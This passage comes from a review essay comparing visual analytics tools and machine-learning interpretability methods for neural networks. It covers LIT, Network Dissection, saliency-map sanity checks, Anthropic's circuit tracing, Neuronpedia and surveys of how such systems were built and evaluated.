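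In another example, the model gets an arithmetic problem wrong, and the developer suspects that notes about the calculations in the prompt are interfering. When the developer removes them, the salience map highlights the right numbers, but the answer is still wrong. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that most salience methods don't predict how a model will behave when the input changes. They recommend using the maps to decide what to edit, then running the edited prompt to test the change.

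Development has since slowed. DepScope's *lit-nlp*, a package-tracking page, dates version 1.3.1 to 20 December 2024, and ecosyste.ms' *lit-nlp* lists it as still the latest release almost two years later. PAIR last updated the code on 20 February 2026, the same day as at least two of its other projects, which looks more like routine upkeep than new work. By August PAIR had archived two related tools, Facets and LLM Comparator, but not LIT or the What-If Tool. Google's *Prompt debugging with LIT* recommends the tool to developers who work with prompts.

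### General or tailored

The best argument for a general tool is that it takes less work to set up. A model builder writes one wrapper and gets ten built-in modules, while using a tailored system for each question would mean finding, installing and learning several programs. Writing the wrapper still takes some skill. *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) describes the What-If Tool as flexible but notes that integrating it requires programming. Most ActiVis users avoided this work, but only because Facebook's staff shared a platform, which people at different organisations don't.

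General tools also handle some tasks less smoothly than specialised ones. *Embedding Atlas* (2025), which presents a tool for embeddings alone, reports that users of existing tools lose time loading data and run into limits on its size. The tool can draw millions of points, far more than LIT could handle. Its designers could concentrate on speed because they had only one kind of display to optimise.

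Tailored systems have a clearer advantage in depth. Tenney and colleagues admit that LIT lacks deep integration with models, so methods that manipulate a model's internal parts require extra code. The search for matching hidden states in LSTMVis and the control over attention in Seq2Seq-Vis depend on knowing how a particular kind of model works. This dependence also ties each tool to that kind of model, and LSTMVis became much less useful when language researchers moved from recurrent networks to transformers. LIT could accept the new models if someone wrote a wrapper.

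The two sides disagree most about how well a general tool fits a particular problem. By Munzner's reasoning, a designer who hasn't identified a particular problem may build something that solves none. For example, *Embedding Comparator* (2019) presents a tool for comparing two embeddings, a task the Embedding Projector had not covered. The tool calculates how much each word's or object's position relative to the others has changed between the two embeddings and directs the user to the largest differences. LIT can place two models' displays side by side, but users have to spot the differences themselves. The Comparator's designers chose PCA as the default partly because the people they interviewed wanted a map that came out the same every time.

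Defenders of general tools can answer that model builders often do not know in advance what problem they will have. The researcher who found the missing feature with the What-If Tool only wanted to see how features affected predictions. Nobody suspected the bug, so no one would have designed a system to find it. A tailored tool is worth building when many people ask the same question for a long time, as they do when comparing embeddings. For a question that comes up once, a general tool is usually the only practical choice.

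Sequence Salience combines the two approaches. Its designers, who included Minsuk Kahng of ActiVis, built a display for one task, debugging prompts, but reused LIT's editor, data table and side-by-side comparison. They had to design a new salience map because LIT's original one wasn't good enough for long prompts.

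## The case for starting from a testable claim: machine-learning interpretability research

Sequence Salience leaves developers to test what a salience map suggests. Many machine-learning interpretability researchers want such a test much earlier, before anyone builds a tool around the map. They see an explanation as a claim about what a model computes. For example, someone who says that a channel detects lamps is predicting that it will be active on lamps and little else, and perhaps that the network will do worse on lamps without it. These researchers want to test the method that produces such claims first, by measurement or intervention, because a good interface would make any mistake more convincing.

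Three works from 2017 to 2020 show how this standard developed. Researchers have since moved to other techniques and larger models but still use the same kinds of test.

### Scoring units against labelled concepts

By 2017 researchers had published many pictures of channels that seemed to detect dogs or wheels, and readers had to judge the pictures for themselves. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced that judgement with a score. They merged several collections of photographs in which people had labelled more than a thousand concepts, such as objects, parts, materials and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. They then ran the photographs through a network and recorded the map of every channel, which they call a unit. For each unit, they marked the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% of all its values. The score of unit k for concept c compares the marked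 regions with the labelled ones across the whole collection:

IoU(k, c) = (area both marked and labelled c) / (area marked, labelled c, or both)

Suppose a unit marks 100 pixels and people labelled 150 pixels as "lamp". If 50 pixels overlap, the combined area is 200 and the score is 50/200, or 0.25. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if it scored above 0.04, so in this example an overlap of ten pixels would be enough. That cutoff is lenient, although they report that other cutoffs left the ranking of networks unchanged.

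They also asked workers on Mechanical Turk whether each label fitted the image patches that most activated its unit. For units that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of a scene-recognition network, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because the collection had too few of the simple colours and textures that early units detect.

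The most important experiment tested whether single units are more interpretable than random mixtures of units. Earlier work had suggested that they are not, in which case the channels that CNNVis and Summit draw would be an arbitrary choice. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of the last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures, using a rotation that later layers could undo exactly. For example, if a lamp produces activations of (1, 0) in two units and a wheel produces (0, 1), a rotation by 45 degrees turns them into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The rotation loses no information, but the second unit now responds equally to both objects. If mixtures were as meaningful as units, the number of concepts with a detector should have stayed about the same, but it fell by 80%.

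This is good evidence that single units are worth studying, at least in that network, but it doesn't show that the network needs them for the concepts in their labels. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) makes this objection and calls for experiments that remove units. It also points out that only about a quarter of the labelled concepts match any unit.

### Maps of a scrambled network

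A salience map for an image highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered to a network's prediction. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that such a map should change a lot if what the network has learned is destroyed. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the top layer and working down, and redrew the maps after each step. In another test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. It memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images, so it had learned nothing about how the images relate to their true labels.

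When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a model's layers, maps made from plain gradients changed, as they should. So did those from GradCAM, which uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients at each ReLU, produced almost the same picture however many layers they randomised, so a developer could hardly use it to debug a model.

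In the maps from two other methods, the outline of a bird was still recognisable after several layers had lost their weights, even though the pattern of positive and negative values no longer correlated with the original. Both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel's value. A black pixel has the value 0, so the product is 0 whatever the gradient, and a white digit on a black background always produces a digit-shaped map. Some maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that "visual inspection is a poor guide" to whether an explanation depends on the model.

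A reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), showed that the outcome of the test also depends on the task. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object, and their maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. Failing the original test is therefore not enough to reject a method. The warning against judging maps by eye still holds, because on an ordinary photograph with one obvious object, a map can look right for the wrong reason.

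### Hypotheses that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) drew a general criticism from such results in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They worked at Facebook, where ActiVis had been running for about three years. They argue that interpretability research relies too much on intuition, and that a striking picture can give people a strong sense that they understand a model, whether or not the picture is faithful to it. They advise being more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels.

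One of their examples, taken from Ferenc Huszár, is a neuron that responds to random static. A program that searches for the single image that most excites this neuron may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static. Summit's synthetic images come from the same kind of search.

Their other evidence is that a neuron can clearly respond to something yet matter little to the network's performance. Researchers had found a neuron in an LSTM that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, but when others switched it off, the network still detected sentiment almost as well. Leavitt and Morcos had also trained image networks with a penalty on neurons that respond much more to some classes than to others. The networks largely worked without such neurons and sometimes performed better. Some units do matter, as Lakretz and colleagues found with their LSTM, so researchers have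 to test the particular units they make claims about.

Leavitt and Morcos show how to make a hypothesis testable by improving one in stages. The first version, "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network, can't be proven wrong because "foundation" is undefined. "We should find feature-selective neurons" is testable, but finding a few proves little. A better version predicts that accuracy will fall if those neurons are switched off. The strongest version predicts that switching off neurons for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, and by more for the more selective neurons. It also includes a competing hypothesis, that removing a pattern spread across many neurons will do more damage than removing single ones. The researcher learns something about the network whichever way the experiment turns out.

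Leavitt and Morcos treat *GAN Dissection* (2019) as a model of good practice. In that study, David Bau and colleagues found groups of units in an image-generating network and manipulated those units to make windows or people appear or disappear. Leavitt and Morcos would still let researchers explore, and they accept that a picture can suggest a hypothesis that someone then tests by another method.

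### Tracing one answer through a language model

Interpretability researchers had meanwhile found many neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as an InceptionV1 channel that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A popular explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. If so, studying single neurons, or labeling them as *Network Dissection* did, would be of limited use, so researchers began to train second models to find better units to study.

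Circuit tracing, a method the AI company Anthropic published in March 2025, builds on this idea. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from October 2024. The method has four steps.

**Features.** In each layer of a transformer, attention moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. The team trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs. Its units are called features, and its training minimises

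reconstruction error + λ × penalty for active features

The penalty keeps most features at zero for any given token, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to accuracy. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active per token. Researchers label a feature by reading texts that activate it.

The team then builds a replacement model by putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts, which excluded easy cases. To make the outputs match exactly, the team adds "error nodes" for each prompt that make up the difference, and copies the original model's attention weights. The replacement may still reach those outputs in a different way.

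**A graph for one prompt.** The nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the likely outputs. With the attention weights fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum, in which earlier feature s contributes to later feature t

Aₛₜ = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the weight between them. An earlier feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1. Another with an activation of 3 and a weight of −0.2 contributes −0.6, so the two together give t an input of 0.4. Even a short prompt can produce millions of these edges. A program keeps roughly the tenth of the nodes that influence the output most, and the researchers group related features by hand. They tried several automatic ways of grouping, but none produced all the groups they needed.

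The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in the original model. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". The graph shows one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another that is more direct. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features, found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is convincing evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised sentence about Dallas wouldn't explain that answer.

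Other interventions gave less clear results. For 36 + 59, the graph has one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku output 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, but Haiku output 91.

Ameisen and colleagues call their validation very coarse. They usually change several features at once and choose the range of layers with the largest effect. In a more systematic test, they compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the measured effect of removing the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions were much worse for effects many layers later.

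Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that their published examples come from the successes. The method often fails because it copies the attention weights without explaining them. When Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended, the graph led from features for option B to the answer "B" and left out how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. In another case, a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. This success rate would frustrate an engineer who had a particular fault to explain, but it is less of a problem for Lindsey and colleagues, who use their examples to show that certain mechanisms exist.

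### Two attribution graphs

Summit's 2019 attribution graph has little in common with Anthropic's apart from the name. Summit's graph summarises a class of photographs, its nodes are the network's own channels, and its edges are counts of photographs. Anthropic's graph covers a single prompt, most of its nodes belong to the replacement model, and each edge is a positive or negative contribution to a sum.

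Summit shows a developer what is typical of tench photographs, but not why the network recognised a particular one. A researcher can use Anthropic's graph to follow one answer, though the model may handle the next prompt differently. Summit has the advantage of reading its edges directly from the network rather than from a second model that might work differently. However, its developers never tested those edges by removing anything, whereas Anthropic's team treats its graph as a hypothesis until an intervention supports it.

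Like Summit's graph, Anthropic's represents suppression badly. It includes negative influences between active features, but by default it omits any feature that other features have completely suppressed. Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features switch off when it recognises a name, so anyone who wants to explain an invented answer has to find out why those features were inactive.

### The interface and Neuronpedia

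After the automatic reduction, a graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore built an interactive interface, which works much like the coordinated views of Summit or ActiVis. Clicking on a node shows texts that activate its feature and the output tokens that the feature promotes. Users can collect the nodes that seem important in a smaller graph and merge them into named groups. Lindsey and colleagues admit that the interface is fairly complex and takes time to learn. The grouping is the least tested part of the method, because Ameisen and colleagues don't measure whether the groups are coherent and leave readers to judge.

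In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a public version. Anthropic fellows Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library *circuit-tracer*, which computes graphs for openly available models such as Gemma-2-2b and displays them in the original interface. Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting the features of language models, hosts the interface, so people can make, annotate and share graphs in a browser. In August, Lin added interventions to the web version (*Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, 2025), which let users change a feature and watch the output change, much as users of Seq2Seq-Vis could force a word in 2018.

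Circuit tracing has begun to cover attention. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, present graphs that break attention down into features, based on work by the OpenMOSS group. The graphs show these features as triangles, and selecting one brings up the pairs of features that made the model attend from one position to another. When the graphs launched on Neuronpedia in April 2026, they were available for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Lin and colleagues also released a public catalogue of interpretability tools and a viewer for a model that OpenAI had trained with few connections so that people could follow them more easily. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, used Neuronpedia to demonstrate their J++ lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents in its intermediate layers.

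Some researchers now doubt that they need a second model. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the confusing channels of InceptionV1, the network behind Summit and its successors, came mostly from flaws in its architecture, not superposition. He reports that with ordinary design improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues examined a language model with 35 billion parameters. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its main MLP layers, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied, and another model could use a description to tell texts that activate the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,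 Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of their sampled cases.

These researchers have returned to the units that Bau and colleagues labelled in 2017 and applied the tests of prediction and removal that Leavitt and Morcos wanted. If the results hold for other models, a future interface could show the network's own neurons without needing error nodes.

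The large laboratories have also changed what they want from the field. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, from reverse-engineering models completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of particular unwanted behaviour. More of the field's questions now come from someone's practical problem, as they do in a design study.

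### How the two communities design

The usual habits of the two communities still differ at every stage of a project:

| | Visual analytics | Machine-learning interpretability research |
|---|---|---|
| Where the question comes from | The work of a group of users, such as Facebook's engineers | A claim about networks, or doubts about an existing method |
| Who is consulted | The intended users, before and during the design | Mainly other researchers; sometimes paid raters who judge labels |
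| What is built | An interactive system | A method or a test, with an interface if the results are hard to read without one |
| What counts as a contribution | An analysis of the users' problem, a design that addresses it, and lessons for other designers | A finding about networks, or a method that other researchers can apply and check |
| What counts as evidence | Case studies, usage scenarios and feedback from users | Scores against a baseline, randomised controls and interventions |

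Interpretability researchers rigorously test whether an explanation reflects the model but tend to neglect whether users want it, while visual analytics researchers tend to do the reverse. The tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* could have exposed a misleading map before anyone put it into a tool, but they don't measure whether model builders want such maps. The ActiVis sessions showed what engineers wanted to see, but nobody checked whether the neurons on the screen affected the predictions.

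### People who worked in both fields

The table describes publication habits better than it describes individual researchers. Chris Olah and Shan Carter, who later worked on *Circuit Tracing*, helped write two interactive articles for Distill, an online machine-learning journal. Olah wrote one of them, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), with the visualization researcher Arvind Satyanarayan and others. Readers can point at part of a photograph, see pictures of what the network detects there, and see how much each detection contributes to the predicted class. The article also maps the combinations of these elements that an interface could offer, a typical exercise in visualization research, and discusses whether readers should trust the result.

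*Activation Atlas* (2019), by Carter and others, shows how exploration can lead to a test. The team collected activations from a million images, arranged them on a UMAP projection, and drew a synthetic picture for the average activation in each cell of a grid. One of the pictures associated with the great white shark looked like the stitching on a baseball. When the team pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network labelled the photograph a great white shark. The hypothesis about baseballs came from looking at the map, and the altered photograph could easily have proved it wrong.

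PAIR, the Google group behind the What-If Tool and LIT, also did interpretability research. Daniel Smilkov of the Embedding Projector and Martin Wattenberg, one of the group's founders, worked with Been Kim on SmoothGrad, which averages salience maps over noisy copies of an image. Kim also worked on *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, in which SmoothGrad's maps changed, as they should, when the labels were shuffled. In 2018 Kim, Wattenberg, James Wexler of the What-If Tool and others published concept activation vectors. A user supplies examples of a concept, such as stripes, and the program finds the matching direction among the activations and measures how strongly a prediction depends on it. The program then repeats the calculation with random examples to check that the result isn't due to chance. The Embedding Projector's custom axes had worked similarly, but without this check.

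Two people who worked on LSTMVis, which began at Harvard, did the same. Hendrik Strobelt co-authored *GAN Dissection*, which Leavitt and Morcos hold up as an example. Sebastian Gehrmann worked with Jesse Vig and others on a 2020 study of gender bias in language models. They changed single neurons and attention heads and measured the effect on the next word. Ameisen and colleagues list this technique, causal mediation analysis, among the most common ways of testing a circuit.

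Circuit tracing also relies on exploration more than its emphasis on interventions suggests. Ameisen and colleagues count "exploratory, hypothesis-free analysis" among the main benefits of their method, and Lindsey and colleagues consider qualitative case studies the best way to judge its value. In practice, they look at a graph first and form a claim afterwards, as a user of LSTMVis would.

The clearest remaining difference between the two fields is how they treat users. Anthropic's researchers designed their interface for their own work, so they could find out what its users needed without interviewing anyone. Neuronpedia offers the same interface to students, hobbyists and engineers who have other models and questions. Sedlmair and colleagues' warning about fellow tool builders applies here too, because an interface that suits the method's inventors may not suit anyone else.

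## How typical these systems were: what surveys of the field counted

ActiVis, LSTMVis, Summit and LIT are well known, so they may not be typical. Surveys cover more of the field, classifying dozens or hundreds of papers by purpose, users and methods. But each survey has its own rules about which works to include, and some apparent trends come from those rules rather than from changes in the field.

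### Six questions about each system

Hohman and colleagues organised their 2018 survey around six questions. "Why" covers interpreting a model, debugging or improving it, comparing several models, and teaching. "Who" separates developers, who know networks well, from model users, who apply known designs or download trained models, and from non-experts. "What" is the part of the model shown, such as the computation graph, the weights, single units, a layer's activations treated as points in space, or totals over many instances. "How" is the type of graphic or interaction. "When" is during or after training. "Where" covers fields of application and places of publication, although the survey's main table records only places of publication. Two of the survey's four authors, Fred Hohman and Duen Horng Chau, later worked on Summit.

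Three systems fit the scheme as follows:

| Question | ActiVis | LSTMVis | TensorFlow Graph Visualizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | Interpreting, debugging | Interpreting, debugging | Debugging |
| Who | Developers, model users | Model users | Developers |
| What | Computation graph, units, activations as points, groups of instances | Hidden states | Computation graph |
| How | Network diagram, projection, inspection of instances | Inspection of groups of instances | Network diagram |
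| When | After training | After training | During training, as part of TensorBoard |
| Where | TVCG | TVCG | TVCG |

The ActiVis entries come from the survey's public data file, where Hohman and colleagues use ActiVis as the example entry for anyone adding a system. The other entries are based on the discussion in the survey's text. TensorBoard is Google's tool for monitoring TensorFlow models.

These labels involve judgement. Hohman and colleagues discuss LSTMVis under model users, although its designers aimed it first at architects, the most expert group. Two of the survey's authors had helped to design ActiVis, so they were classifying their own work. None of the survey's six questions covers whether a system helped anyone.

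Garcia, Telea and colleagues (2018) use a simpler scheme in *A task-and-technique centered survey on visual analytics for deep learning model engineering*, sorting tools by whether they show a network's architecture, its training or the features it has learned.

### Which works the surveys included

Hohman and colleagues drew on visualization and machine-learning conferences, workshops, preprints, Distill and company blogs, and they included machine-learning papers with static pictures. Their table lists 38 representative works, among them *Network Dissection* and Tzeng and Ma's system from 2005. Because the table is a selection, its percentages describe what four researchers considered important.

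*A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) came closer to a complete count. Three doctoral students went through ten years of the main visualization journals and conferences, reading titles first, then abstracts, then full papers where necessary. They added a few works from elsewhere, for a total of 259 papers covering all of machine learning, not just neural networks.

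For *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning* (2023), La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues searched databases and ten years of visualization and machine-learning venues, and followed up papers from earlier surveys, including the one by Hohman and colleagues. They collected 196 papers and kept 67. Each had to present an interactive system, test it on a deep network and use it to explain the network's behaviour. They left out teaching tools, static pictures, tools for embeddings, and systems that only monitor or improve performance.

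CNNVis, ActiVis, LSTMVis, Seq2Seq-Vis, Summit, Bluff, NeuroCartography and the What-If Tool passed this filter, but the Embedding Projector did not. LIT seems to be missing too. Its code is public, but it isn't on La Rosa and colleagues' list of every system for which they found public code.

The surveys' inclusion rules also affect when the field appears to have begun. La Rosa and colleagues found one qualifying paper from 2015, one from 2016 and 19 from 2020, and they date the field's beginning to 2015–2016. Tzeng and Ma's system is ten years older, but a search covering only ten years of work on deep networks would not find it.

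### Mostly tools for experts

In slides that summarise their survey, Hohman and colleagues count 30 of the 38 works as designed for developers and 11 for non-experts. La Rosa and colleagues use the three roles from LSTMVis and assign each system to the least expert group that could use it. They count 27 systems for architects, 30 for trainers and 10 for end users.

In both surveys, experts were the main audience, but the two can't show whether the balance between experts and laypeople shifted. The share of work for laypeople was 29% in the earlier survey and 15% in the later one, but La Rosa and colleagues excluded tools made for teaching. The earlier survey's non-expert tools included several of these, such as TensorFlow Playground, a web page where anyone can train a tiny network. La Rosa and colleagues also used "end user" to mean people with little or no knowledge of deep learning, such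 as doctors, whereas the LSTMVis team had meant technical people.

Only 19 of the 67 systems were tied to a particular application, most commonly games (five), linguistics (four) and medicine (four). Unlike Summit, none of these 19 shows what individual parts of a network have learned to detect. La Rosa and colleagues suspect that such displays are less useful to people who know their own field but not neural networks, though they want this confirmed on more systems.

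### What the systems showed

Interpretation was a purpose of 36 of the 38 early works that Hohman and colleagues surveyed. In 33 of them, people could examine particular instances or groups of instances. Summit, which came out a year after the survey, was partly a reaction to this focus on instances.

La Rosa and colleagues sort explanations into five types, and a system can belong to several:

| Type of explanation | What the user wants to know | Systems | Example |
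|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which parts of the input mattered | 40 | Attention lines in Seq2Seq-Vis |
| Learned features | What parts of the network detect | 22 | Channels in Summit |
| Model behaviour | How the model reacts to a whole set of inputs | 13 or 18 | Subsets in ActiVis |
| Counterfactuals | What would change the output | 8 | Nearest counterfactual in the What-If Tool |
| Examples | Which data the model treats as similar | 7 | Neighbours in Seq2Seq-Vis |

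The survey gives both totals for model behaviour in different parts. It also applies its categories loosely elsewhere, counting LSTMVis among the counterfactual systems although that system's search doesn't require a different prediction.

Feature attribution was thus the usual choice, so the weaknesses of salience maps and attention affect much of the field. Only five systems included GradCAM, LIME or SHAP, three popular methods (SHAP, like LIME, estimates importance by altering the input). Many of the others used older methods. Most systems offered a single fixed method, and La Rosa and colleagues cite just three that let users adjust it or pick another.

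Convolutional networks were the most common subject until 2018. Transformers then spread quickly and appeared in 42% of the 2021 papers. Generative networks remained rare. La Rosa and colleagues also measured how much time passed between when a network design was published and when a system for it was published. The median gap was four years overall and two for transformers. In a quarter of the cases involving recurrent networks, the gap was 20 years or more, but this is misleadingly long. The LSTM dates from 1997, so a tool built for it in 2017 would have a gap of 20 years even if every language researcher was still using LSTMs.

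Nearly all of the 22 systems for learned features take a trained network as input, and La Rosa and colleagues name only two that let users see what a network learns as it trains. Hohman and colleagues had described a more active field of training tools, such as DeepEyes, which identifies layers that have stabilised and filters that contribute nothing. The surveys differ partly because the later one, by La Rosa and colleagues, excluded tools that only track or improve performance.

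The count by Yuan and colleagues puts all these systems in proportion:

| Stage | Purpose | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Before model building | Improving data | 31 |
| | Improving input features | 6 |
| During model building | Understanding a model | 30 |
| | Diagnosing faults in training | 19 |
| | Steering a model towards better results | 29 |
| After model building | Exploring results on static data | 43 |
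| | Exploring results on data that change over time | 101 |

Papers in the "after model building" group use a model's output to study something else, usually without showing how the model works, so the category differs from "after training" in the other surveys. Systems that explain a trained network, such as ActiVis, fall under understanding a model. Understanding and diagnosis together make up 49 of the 259 papers (19%), and some of those deal with models other than neural networks. Visualization researchers who worked with machine learning more often used it to analyse data than studied how it worked.

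### Looking versus changing

In 37 of the 67 systems, users could only look at what the system had loaded. Another 20 let users change the input, and only 10 let them change something inside the model, such as attention weights, as Seq2Seq-Vis did.

La Rosa and colleagues count only six systems, including Seq2Seq-Vis, that help users verify an idea as well as explore. They leave out LSTMVis, which is strict but consistent with its designers' own view that it could only offer clues. Most systems in the field helped users find patterns but left them to do the testing themselves.

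### Maturity and code

La Rosa and colleagues consider feature attribution the most mature of their five types, meaning that its graphics, interactions and algorithms are the most developed. This is little evidence of whether a model builder could install a system and load a model into it, so they checked that separately.

For 42 of the 67 systems, they found only the paper. (They also give this number as 45, but only 42 fits their other totals.) Two more had an online demonstration, and 23 had public code. Hohman and colleagues had written in 2018 that releasing code was "now the norm", but they were describing machine learning and visualization together, including libraries such as TensorFlow. The later count better reflects how often code was released for interactive systems.

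Three members of La Rosa's team then tried the code and settled each grade by majority vote. They found four systems difficult to use because the documentation was thin. The other 19 were easy to run, and their results were easy to reproduce. Twelve of those were also easy to extend, especially the What-If Tool and one other system, which work as plug-ins. So about four-fifths of the released systems worked well for researchers, though the grades don't measure whether model builders used them. Those 19 systems make up only 28% of the whole collection.

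Public code was more common among the famous systems than in the collection as a whole. Of the eight named above that passed the filter, all but CNNVis and ActiVis had it (75%, compared with 34% overall). Public code may have helped make them famous.

Even with the code, connecting a new model usually meant following instructions specific to that system. La Rosa and colleagues want a standard software layer between deep-learning libraries and graphics libraries, so that a system could accept many models without custom work for each one. LIT's typed wrappers serve this purpose only within LIT.

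### Gaps that remained

La Rosa and colleagues' 2023 survey repeats several complaints from Hohman and colleagues' 2018 survey. Hohman and colleagues wanted systems that could handle the newest and largest models without slowing their development. La Rosa and colleagues found that most systems still dealt with standard convolutional networks and a small number of classes. The earlier survey warned that many linked views on one screen can overwhelm people and recommended involving interface designers. The later one asks for more guidance within the systems, because users have to work out for themselves why a highlighted region matters. Both call for better evaluation, and La Rosa and colleagues propose shared data and tasks for comparing systems.

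Of the papers' 234 authors, 170 came from visual analytics, and only 23 had published at least two papers on explainable AI. People such as Strobelt and Gehrmann, who worked in both fields, were therefore exceptions. La Rosa and colleagues connect this separation with the outdated explanation methods and expect closer collaboration to shorten the delay. They also call the advantages of the systems "undeniable", but their figures don't establish this, because they counted designs, users and code, and only five of the 67 papers included a quantitative user study.

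Later writers have repeated this confident view. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (2025), a survey of methods for making language models safer, says that visual tools for these models were inspired by the effectiveness of earlier ones, and cites La Rosa and colleagues among its sources. The survey does show which ideas carried over to language models. Six of the tools it cites, including LIT, display the importance of tokens or the attention between them. Four, including Seq2Seq-Vis and LIT, let people edit tokens or attention weights and see the effect.

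*State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (Brossier, 2026) covers a different use of language models in visualization research. It reviews 48 papers in which the model is part of the interface and helps people query data or create, explain and navigate charts. The researchers in these studies aren't trying to examine the model's internals.

### Tools without papers

*Interpretation Meets Safety* also covers Neuronpedia, a website that would never turn up in a search of visualization journals. Many tools that companies build for their own staff would not turn up either. ActiVis was installed at Facebook, and the surveys include it only because its designers also wrote a paper about it.

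Counting papers also favours new kinds of graphic, because a researcher can't publish an ordinary line chart as a contribution. Yet Hohman and colleagues describe line charts of a model's errors during training as a staple. They call TensorBoard, which devotes much of its screen to such charts, arguably the best-known system for developers. A tool that only drew such charts would not meet La Rosa and colleagues' criteria for inclusion, however many people relied on it.

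## Do small case studies show that a system helps?

Most evaluations in visual analytics resemble the three one-hour sessions with ActiVis. A few experts try the system on real data, say what they notice and give their opinion of it. Visualization researchers disagree about whether such sessions show that a system helps.

### What reviewers object to

Wu, Deng and colleagues (2022) set out to answer the critics in *In Defence of Visual Analytics Systems*. They asked 24 researchers, who had led the work on 47 systems, what reviewers had objected to in their papers. The team sorted the 257 criticisms in the answers into 36 types, then asked 17 researchers how they would reply to each type. One of the six authors, Shixia Liu, had worked on CNNVis.

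All the interviewees build visual analytics systems, and the first group summarised its reviews instead of quoting them. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what the field argues about, but they can't show whether the systems work.

Wu and colleagues also examined the 30 papers at IEEE VIS 2021 whose main contribution was a visual analytics system. These papers cover all fields of application, including medicine and car engineering, not only deep learning.

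| Evaluation | Papers | Mean number of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Observing real users at work with the system | 22 | 4.7 |
| Usage scenario with an imagined user | 12 | none |
| Showing the system to experts and asking their opinion | 5 | 5.6 |
| Testing only the algorithms | 5 | none |
| Controlled experiment against another system | 3 | 18 |

Some papers combined several of these methods. Of the 22 observational studies, 21 collected opinions, usually in interviews. At most two of the 30 papers measured how well participants performed a task. Yet 27 papers listed their evaluation as a contribution, more than the 23 that listed the system itself.

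### Complexity, generality, unstable maps and imagined users

Many reviewers had complained that the displays were needlessly complex. Four of the 17 researchers interviewed replied that complex problems make complex displays unavoidable. Eight thought the complexity made systems too hard to learn and use, and they blamed the pursuit of novel designs. Reviewers also often objected that a design wasn't novel enough, so simplifying a display could draw that complaint instead. One of the four who defended complexity also said that many systems are never used because they are too complicated. Some interviewees reasonably argued that an inelegant system succeeds if it improves people's work, but someone then has to show that it did.

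Several interviewees said they build a system for one problem and don't aim for it to generalize. That is fair for a team like the one at Facebook, whose users shared a platform. It is less satisfactory for readers who want lessons for their own designs, and only three of the 30 papers offered open-source code as a contribution.

Wu and colleagues record no real reply to the complaint that projections are unstable. Methods such as t-SNE can give different maps of the same data depending on how they are initialized. People in the fields covered by *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* mostly use simpler linear projections such as PCA, while visual analytics systems more often use t-SNE and UMAP.

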